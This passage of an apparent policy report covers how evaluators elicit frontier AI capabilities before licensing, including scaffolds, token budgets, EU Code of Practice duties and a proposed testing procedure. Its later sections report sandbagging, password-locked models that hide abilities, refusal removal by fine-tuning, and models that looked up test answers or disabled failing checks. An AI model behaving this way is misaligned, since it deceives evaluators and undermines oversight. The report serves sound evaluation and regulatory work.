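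The 29-point difference also has other sources. Epoch's usual harness limits tokens, but the co-mathematician had no token limit and could spend up to 48 hours on a problem. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate Google reasoning system. Repeated review sometimes does harm, because an agent that cannot fix a flawed proof may rewrite it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw.

### Whether newer models catch up with older scaffolds

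The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has tracked the effect of scaffolds across several generations of models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, to compare the strongest models in a simple ReAct loop with the best agents that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. Historically, even the newest and strongest model in a simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent.

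On that test, a good scaffold improved results more than moving to the next generation of models did. A regulator who tested only in the simple loop could have approved a model that, in an outsider's scaffold, did better than the next generation would in that loop.

The gap had begun to close in AISI's latest tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, whether scores were nearing the top of the benchmark, or whether scaffold builders needed time to adapt to new models. Land also expected the gap to narrow, and reported that models released after the December submission had already reduced it at a fraction of the cost. This suggests that outsiders may have less to add to newer models, but it does not make older approved models any safer, since the scaffolds built for them still work.

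### How much developers leave for outsiders to add

Several comparisons from 2026 suggest that changing a coding agent's scaffold makes little difference to its success rate. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study that ran five models in three scaffolds on nearly 500 programming tasks. Success rates with the most elaborate and the simplest scaffolds were equivalent to within five points, although the third scaffold did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered which tasks an agent solved about as often as rerunning the same agent unchanged. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) reports differences of 0 to 8 points between three open-source scaffolds, although the number of tokens used per solved task varied up to fortyfold.

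Stronger models may also depend less on scaffolds, or harnesses, made for them. The software company Ramp tested models in their developers' harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) highlights the largest and smallest changes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in the generic harness and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.4 lower, while the much weaker GPT-6 Luna scored 9.8 lower. Strength cannot be the whole explanation, because Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8, although they score almost the same on a general capability index.

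Added components can also fail to improve a model's results. ARC Prize (2026) noted that one winning entry in an ARC-AGI-3 competition, built on the template for gpt-oss-120b, got its best score with all its added components switched off.

An average can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks, and it succeeded on 48.8 per cent in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0 per cent in a neutral one. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 percentage points behind on repairs to existing software but almost 24 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, so the difference between task types needs a fresh test.

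Outside programming, the evidence that scaffolds matter less for stronger models is weaker. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on general tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to it. The gap between scaffolds for Opus was 28 points excluding attempts affected by a software fault, and 14 points counting them as failures. For GPT-5.5 it was only 6. Starace had switched reasoning off for every model, which probably made a scaffold's planning steps more valuable than they would be in normal use. The basic scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so scaffold structure may not explain the whole gap.

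These results suggest that a simple but competent agent loop now draws out most of a strong model's programming ability, so a regulator who tests with one has little reason to expect much better performance from the next general-purpose coding scaffold. But outsiders may still be able to add considerable capability on long or specialised tasks for which no developer has built a scaffold.

### Dangerous tasks

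None of these pairs measures a dangerous ability directly. The closest evidence is from biology, where AISI gave models web search and specialist software and asked them to design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. By 2025 the models could find the right sequences in online databases from a general description, but errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order still kept them from completing a design. AISI reported no scores for the same models without the tools, so these results don't show how much the tools contributed.

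In cybersecurity, AISI said it could not precisely separate the contribution of scaffold design from that of the model. It also acknowledged that its simple scaffold and token limit lead it to underestimate the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Even so, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of AISI's test sets. A better scaffold could barely have raised those scores, so measuring what it adds would require a harder test.

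How far the gains carry over to other tasks probably depends on which technique produced them. Retrying and choosing among answers work best when the agent can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Someone looking for software flaws can check by attacking a private copy, so results from programming are likely to apply to much of this work. A biological experiment may take weeks, and a failure may not show which step went wrong. In biology, tools for finding information therefore seem likely to help more than repeated attempts. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss partly fit this pattern, since web browsing helped the model with biology but did little on hacking puzzles. Better memory should help with any long task, harmful or not.

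A scaffold around a hosted model leaves the developer's filters in place, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and remove its refusals as well as adding a scaffold. A regulator has to test these changes together rather than add up gains measured separately, because fine-tuning and a scaffold may correct the same weakness, or one may make the other more effective.

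## Estimating what more computing at run time can add

Letting a model work for longer or make more attempts can improve its results, even if its weights and scaffold stay the same. A regulator can estimate the effect by running the same model in the same scaffold at several token budgets. AISI did this in 2026 and found large gains on some tasks and almost none on others. Falling prices make longer runs affordable.

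### Serial and parallel use of tokens

The person running an agent can use extra tokens serially, by letting it continue a single attempt, or in parallel, by starting several separate attempts and keeping any that succeeds. If ten independent attempts each have a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The real figure is usually lower because, as with gpt-oss, attempts often fail in the same way. Parallel attempts are useless if the tokens run out before any of them reaches the decisive step.

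*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports an extreme example of a token limit set too low. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, an agent passed only 1 of 48 runs in which it had to build a simulation, because it ran out of tokens before writing anything. With 230,000, it passed 32 of 62.

METR (2026) describes an agent's ability as a function s(x), the score it reaches for an expenditure x, which may be in money, time or tokens. A test with a fixed token budget gives one point on that curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the same model and scaffold would achieve with more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the main AISI paper on the subject, measure the slope at the end of the curve as

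g = [y(n) − y(n/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where n is the largest budget tested and y(n) is the score, in per cent, reached within n tokens. A model that goes from 40 to 43 per cent over the last doubling is gaining at a rate of about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Below 1 point, they call the remaining growth weak. Even a flat curve doesn't establish a ceiling, since a different scaffold, or the same tokens divided among more attempts, might still raise the score.

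### AISI's cyber tests

Until late 2025, extra computing budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reported that this had changed. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and compacted older messages, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones.

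In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved with more tokens, but newer ones gained more. AISI's later research summary, *More compute, more capability*, adds that the latest models scored higher still with 100 million tokens or more.

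At the 50-million limit, these long runs cost about $10 each on average and less than $60 at most, though some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag set would cost about $3,550, which a regulator could easily afford for one model. Harder tasks, more repeats and more models would raise the cost.

AISI warned that its samples were large enough to show the rise but too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and any plateaus could shift. Models using the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used long budgets, which suggests that much of the ability comes from the model, though AISI could not measure the scaffold's share. Lyptus Research also found that a larger budget helped, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety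 researchers find*. When it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the length of task that the model completed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

Irregular also proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget grows, this figure first falls because more attempts finish, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker with many possible targets would probably stop near the lowest point, but one who needs a single success against a valuable target might spend far more. The budget with the lowest cost per success is therefore a poor guide to the most the model can do.

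### Software, mathematics and medicine

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern held outside cybersecurity by running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five other tests. All the models used the same simple ReAct loop with compaction, and each attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right, and in the other five they told it only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it kept giving essentially the same one. The score counted the best answer in each attempt.

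The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the top of the range that published tests typically use.

| Test | Typical published budget, in tokens | Budget in this study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench: work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath: 12 public problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
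| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's summary reports a larger rise for software, of about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible, because published software tests often allow far more than 1 million tokens and most of the improvement comes before the top of their usual range. A regulator would therefore miss little of the improvement by matching the highest published token limits, but would miss much of it by stopping at 1 million. On TerminalBench, however, all six models were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the highest limits tested. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it rests on only twelve problems and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

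On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens as attempts got longer. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten separate attempts, the share of cases with at least one answer above the pass mark rose from 50 to 78 per cent. The practical gain would be smaller, because the pass mark was the median score and a user without medical training might not recognise the best of ten answers. AISI thinks that extra tokens, like retries, help most where an agent can check its own work. None of the seven tests covered dangerous biology.

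Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each was right and 9 points when it was not. AISI gave such feedback in its cyber tests, which seems reasonable for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target. A test that gives feedback would overstate what someone could achieve without it.

Dividing the budget among ten attempts added only 3 to 6 points on the software and mathematics tests. Short attempts did worse than one long attempt until the total budget reached at least several million tokens. The newest models benefited least, and three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

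At very large budgets, separate attempts may again add more than one long session. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on chess's Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Starting ten times as many independent sessions and keeping the best result gains 400 points, because the best result is ten times as likely to come from the larger group. By the largest budgets, every system was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase in session length. A regulator therefore has to test both longer sessions and more numerous ones.

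McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models did better with large budgets because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. The newer models did not always use fewer tokens on the tasks they solved, however, so a budget that was ample for one generation may be too small for the next. But on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors.

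### How many tokens a long task needs

AISI compared the time that a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens needed = c × (human time)^b

where c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

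AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are useful only as rough orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than AISI's own exponent allows. That exponent implies that a task sixty times as long should need at most sixty times as many tokens, but going from thousands to millions takes at least a hundredfold increase.

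A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. A likely reason, given in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, is that harder tasks often inherently require more steps.

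But human time poorly predicts how many tokens a single task needs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software tasks and found only a modest rank correlation, 0.32, between engineers' difficulty ratings and the tokens that agents used. About 7 per cent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The study counted all the tokens the agents used, and its tasks covered a much narrower range of lengths than AISI's, so it does not refute the power law. It suggests that a regulator could use human time to decide which groups of tasks need large token budgets, but not to predict how many tokens a particular task will need. AISI has tested the relationship only in software and cybersecurity.

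### A licence limit of eight hours

Suppose a regulator refuses any model whose 80 per cent time horizon on cyber tasks is longer than eight hours. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would need, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI estimates that for current frontier models the horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The regulator would therefore approve such a model if it was tested with the smaller budget but refuse it if it was tested with the larger one.

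A simple interpolation shows where the verdict would change. If the horizon follows a power law between AISI's two estimates, then

horizon = 2 hours × (budget / 2.5 million)^0.65

and it reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens. At the prices in the March study, an attempt of that length would cost tens of dollars at most. Nearly any modifier could pay for it on the day of approval, so testing at 2.5 million tokens would leave an elicitation gap. The choice of budget doesn't always decide the outcome. AISI also describes a recent model whose horizon went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which would pass either way.

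Both ends of the 2-to-14-hour range are uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, says the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on all six long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only two hours. The two-hour estimate comes from a curve fitted to many results and may understate the strongest model's horizon.

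AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare models over time, but this makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million.

### When running the model gets cheaper

A modifier with a budget of B dollars can buy B/q tokens when the price per token is q. If q falls, the modifier moves along the curve to a higher score. Suppose a dangerous task needs a run that costs $500 at approval, and the modifier has $100. If prices fall fivefold in a year, the run costs $100 and the modifier can afford it. C(M, t, B) has then risen even though the weights, the scaffold and the budget are unchanged.

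In the eight-hour example, suppose the modifier's budget bought 2.5 million tokens at approval. If the price fell fivefold, the same budget would buy 12.5 million tokens, and the interpolated horizon would be 5.7 hours. If the price fell tenfold, the horizon would be 8.9 hours, which is above the limit.

The five- to tenfold range comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the lowest price available at the time. On the science test, the yearly fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest band of scores to 31-fold for the highest.

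Other estimates differ widely. Emberson and Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that could match each level of performance, and found that its cost had dropped roughly thirteenfold a year since 2023. Epoch AI used the same figure in a September 2026 headline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that listed prices per token, adjusted for quality, fell much more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year, and did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu could not determine from the data whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. The data relied on token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they are not enough to refute the thirteenfold estimate.

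| Estimate | What it follows | $500 after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | About $38 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given test score | $50–100 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Listed price per token at equal capability | About $300 |
| Zhu, same models over time | Listed price per token of each existing model | About $466 |

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test on analogue circuits, shows how such measures can diverge on the same data. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. But for questions that both older and recent models had answered with full credit, the median cost of such an answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents. The cost of answering any one question had generally risen, because the length of answers grew faster than token prices fell.

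The last row of the table is often the most relevant to an approval, because the approved weights stay the same. The larger estimates include the effect of replacing an older model with a newer, more efficient one that performs equally well. Zhu found that the listed prices of existing models fell by only about 7 per cent a year. If that continued, price alone would make a hosted model more dangerous only slowly, unless its developer cut the price or offered discounts that the lists omit.

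The cost of running open weights could fall faster than that, because anyone can move them to better hardware or more efficient software. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual fall in cost to algorithmic progress, but their definition of that progress includes better training data and new model designs, which cannot be applied to finished weights. A tenfold annual fall is therefore a pessimistic assumption for an unchanged model. It is more plausible if a modifier trains a smaller model to imitate the approved one.

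A budget in dollars may also be the wrong measure for an attacker who would otherwise hire an expert. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, counts a task as affordable only if the model completes it for less than a set fraction of the human cost, and tries fractions from 1/4 to 1/32. By this test, even an expensive long run can be affordable if hiring a human would cost far more.

Price matters most for the longest tasks. A billion-token run would cost about $1,200 at $60 for 50 million tokens, the top of AISI's range in March. A tenfold fall in price would bring that to about $120, while a 7 per cent fall would leave it above $1,100. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running each new generation of frontier models was rising three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A regulator may therefore have to spend more on testing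 each new applicant even as matching earlier models' performance becomes cheaper.

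## Setting the standard for testing before approval

The same model can fail a dangerous task in its ordinary form, pass it after a week of fine-tuning, and pass it easily with a good scaffold and a large token budget. If a licensing law only required developers to test their models, each developer could choose its own set-up and submit the most reassuring result. The law would therefore have to state how much effort testers must put into getting a model to perform dangerous tasks.

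### Three possible standards

A regulator could test the model as sold, with its safeguards on and its usual tools. This costs the least, other testers can easily repeat it, and the result describes what most customers will get. But a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, as when gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that a commercial service's usage limits may prevent outside testers from making enough attempts for a reliable result. If the weights are open, misusers can also change the model, so the result may not describe the version they use.

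A much stricter standard would be based on what a model can do with the best elicitation available to anyone, at any cost. In the notation introduced earlier, this is C(M, t₀, B) with no limit on the budget B. It leaves out only methods that nobody has found yet. But testers could never finish, because after every failed attempt someone could propose better training data or a longer run. The most effective methods may also be trade secrets. A regulator might also refuse a model because a government could make it dangerous for $100 million, although a government with that much to spend might be able to train a model of its own.

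A more practical standard is the best result that a defined misuser could get. The regulator specifies this person's or group's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, data, time and computing budget. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes malicious actors in similar terms. With a clear definition, testers know when they can stop, and critics can challenge a particular assumption, as METR did with the adversary that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss. The standard doesn't cover anyone with more resources than the definition allows, or anyone who starts from a version that another firm has already improved. It also takes more preparation, because somebody has to find out what skills and resources real misusers have.

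If the misuser can afford the ordinary product, the scores must come in this order:

score as sold ≤ C(M, t₀, B) ≤ C(M, t₀, no limit)

A regulator could define several types of misuser, such as a lone amateur with $1,000, a criminal group with $100,000 and a firm with $5 million, and test what each could make the model do. This would show roughly how much money and skill it takes to make the model dangerous. The regulator should still test the product as sold to find out how well the safeguards work.

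Drug regulation offers a precedent for testing a product after deliberate tampering. Some opioid painkillers come as tablets designed to resist crushing or dissolving. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2015, a company that wants to label such a tablet abuse-deterrent should have a laboratory try to defeat the design, by simple and sophisticated methods, and compare it with an ordinary tablet. Further studies measure how quickly the altered drug enters the blood and how much experienced recreational users like its effect. In 2017 the FDA asked the maker of one crush-resistant opioid, Opana ER, to take it off the market because misuse had shifted from snorting to injecting. A test limited to snorting would have missed that danger, and an AI test limited to the most familiar modifications could miss others. Altered AI models also spread more easily than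 altered tablets, because one person can modify a model and others can copy it, whereas each tablet has to be altered separately.

### The elicitation duty in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has the nearest thing to a legal standard for elicitation. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and a Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Independent experts wrote the Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

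The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and says that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* states that even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

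Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories must minimise the risk that testing draws out too little of a model's capability and the risk that the model deceives its testers. Its examples of suitable methods include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and changing the scaffold, the tools or the amount of computing at run time.

At a minimum, the appendix requires the signatory to match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers in the risk scenario being examined. The signatory must also match the context in which it expects people to use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold and tools. That context includes products the signatory plans or is considering, as well as existing products built around similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

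The Code thus adopts the defined misuser as a minimum and also calls for state-of-the-art methods. But it leaves the developer to describe the misuser and sets no budget, so two developers could comply in good faith while assuming very different attackers. The requirement to match the expected context covers scaffolds that exist or that the developer has in mind. This reduces the elicitation gap but does little about methods that outsiders invent later. The Code relies on a safety margin and updates to deal with those.

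A developer's written policy may mention elicitation without explaining why its tests are strong enough. The graders in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 50 per cent on this point. The policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but did not connect them to the efforts a particular misuser might make.

### How far a small budget goes

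Even someone misusing a model with very little computing power can do much more than run it once. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with 8 hours on a single H100 processor, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and a basic scaffold, but no help from a stronger model or outside information.

Wei and colleagues examined five ways to improve this agent. The attacker could retry a task, allow longer attempts, or have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure. Before the attack, the attacker could fine-tune the model on its own successful solutions or have it redesign the steps the scaffold follows. On 36 hacking puzzles from a contest for high-school students, the attacker could raise the success rate by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline.

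Some of these methods work only if the attacker can reset the target, so they are less useful against a live server. Improvements made before the attack matter more there, and they carry over to other targets. A regulator therefore has to specify whether the misuser assumed in its tests can practise on a target that can be reset.

The model was small and the puzzles were easy, so the study is weak evidence of what frontier models can do, but it is more useful as a check on testing practice. Wei and colleagues compared their method with earlier evaluations and found that those in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied only the number of attempts. The evaluation in a joint British and American government report on OpenAI's o1 also varied the length of each attempt. None of the three reports covered tests in which the model could improve its instructions,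 weights or scaffold, although all of this fitted within the budget of 8 processor-hours.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared the wording of Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had reported about elicitation.

| Developer and model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, several attempts, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after failures, and versions without refusals in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
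| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts at hacking puzzles, tools, scaffolds, prompting and versions without refusals, but often without saying which tests used which method |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, prompt engineering, and 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

A company may have done more than it reported, and some of these models, such as Meta's Llama 4, came out before the EU duties applied. The comparison covers only models from 2025, so it cannot show whether developers elicited the capabilities of their 2026 models more thoroughly. But it illustrates why a regulator would need to specify what a report must contain. From OpenAI's description, for instance, an outsider could not tell whether a low score in a given field came from a version that still refused to answer.

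### A test procedure

No regulator has yet prescribed a full sequence of elicitation tests, but one could be built from existing guidance. AISI's protocol covers the design of the experiments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. This advice is mainly for question-and-answer tests, but much of it also applies to agents.

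Before testing begins, the regulator writes down the assumed misuser, the tasks, the planned analysis and the score that would lead to refusal. This step, called preregistration, stops either side from moving the threshold once results come in. If the regulator also publishes the threshold, outsiders can check the decision, which METR could not fully do for gpt-oss. AISI's protocol also calls for a baseline and a small pilot study.

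The testers then divide the tasks into separate groups. The International Network suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for initial exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the set-up, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. If testers tune a scaffold on the tasks they report, it may work only on those tasks, and the score would then overstate the model's ability. But a smaller final set makes the score less precise. A quarter of AISI's 71 hacking puzzles is about 18 tasks, and a success rate near 50 per cent on 18 tasks has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a regulator would do better to keep a larger set of final tasks that applicants never see.

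Testing starts with a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or the testers fine-tune the refusals away. The testers run this version and the released version on the same tasks so that they can later distinguish lost safeguards from gains in ability.

Next the testers choose a scaffold and tools. A simple, competent loop is a sensible start. The testers then try the settings the developer recommends to customers, because those settings accounted for most of Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3. They also try the best public scaffolds for similar tasks and any specialist software the misuser could obtain. AISI's list of techniques includes having several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

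The testers then fine-tune the model, using the data, skill and money that the misuser would have. Afterwards, they need to revise the prompts and the scaffold, because a fine-tuned model may use its tools differently. For example, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for hacking usually ignored its browser. A team that finalized the scaffold before fine-tuning could miss such a problem.

Once the set-up is stable, the testers raise the token budget until the curve flattens or the misuser's money runs out. If the money runs out first, the score describes only that misuser, and the report should show that the curve was still rising. Testers can estimate the value of further attempts without making all of them. If c of n runs at a task succeeded, the formula that Wei and colleagues use for the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

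1 − W(n − c, k) / W(n, k)

where W(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. With 3 successes in 12 runs, a single attempt has a 25 per cent chance of success, and four attempts have a 75 per cent chance. This applies to a misuser who can recognise a success and can afford to fail.

Throughout the process, the testers also read transcripts, the records of what the model did. They look for failures that a misuser could easily correct, such as a misread instruction, an answer in the wrong format, a broken tool or an unnoticed refusal. They also look for false successes. The International Network reports that models have searched for a test's answers online and disabled checks that their work did not pass. After a correction, the testers rerun the tuning tasks. When several rounds of changes bring no improvement, they run the final tasks once.

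The report lists every set-up that the testers tried, including those that failed, with its cost and the uncertainty of the result. AISI has its own researchers report negative results too. Under the Code, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities, and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator can then see whether a low score followed a serious effort or a single unsuccessful prompt.

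### Whether testers can find a hidden ability

A model may have an ability that it does not show under ordinary prompting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning reveals such abilities. So that they would know which abilities were hidden, the researchers trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

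Fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and math problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries less information than a full solution. Training on one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

When a less capable model supplied the example solutions, performance often stayed far below the level the password unlocked, however many examples the team used. Reinforcement learning needed no examples, only a way to recognise correct answers, and it recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model started out imitating such a weak model that it rarely found a correct solution to learn from. These limits matter for dangerous abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody could supply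 good examples of them.

These models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and each followed a simple rule about when to perform. In another experiment, with tiny models trained from scratch to hide an ability, recovering the ability took two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that an ability hidden for other reasons might be harder to bring out. The experiments tested only for abilities that a prompt could reveal, so they do not measure what tools or extensive further training could add.

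A capable model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The International Network advises testers to report any sign that a model knows it is under test, but adds that the absence of such signs proves nothing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to detect models that others had trained to underperform. Further training helped bring out hidden abilities, but the study warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The team tried several other promising techniques only after learning which models were sandbagging. With ten models and one team, the study was too small to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

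These results give regulators a strong reason to require fine-tuning with good examples. If fine-tuning on a few examples sharply raises a score, the model probably had the ability already. If the score stays flat, that is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, especially if the examples were poor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

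### What outside testers need

An outside team cannot follow this procedure through an ordinary customer account. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can send inputs and read outputs, and may also see the model's written reasoning and use a helpful-only version. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal values. With white-box access, they can inspect and change all the model's internal states and define what the fine-tuning rewards.

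The procedure involves fine-tuning, so it needs at least grey-box access. Access to internal values can also make the tests more precise. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3. Testers who can see the probabilities can read that figure directly, while testers who see only the sampled answers would need many of them to estimate it. With deeper access, testers can also find abilities that prompts miss. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Hofstätter and colleagues, among others, on this point.

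Testers also need information. If they know which hazardous subjects the training data covered, they can look for the corresponding abilities. They can learn from the developer's own results which set-ups have already worked. Under the Code, evaluators should have relevant training data and past results where appropriate, along with adequate computing, staff and engineering support.

Time is often the scarcest resource. The Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers using existing tools can usually find only obvious problems, and they have no time to build a scaffold or repeat a failed test. Someone misusing open weights has no such deadline. If the regulator defines a misuser as having six months, a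 four-week test needs more people or better tools to match that effort.

Developers may want to limit access because a tester could leak a method for getting past the safeguards, and because the model's internal values can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues propose remedies that other industries use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs and testing rooms on the developer's premises. Testers can also fine-tune and inspect a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These arrangements take staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

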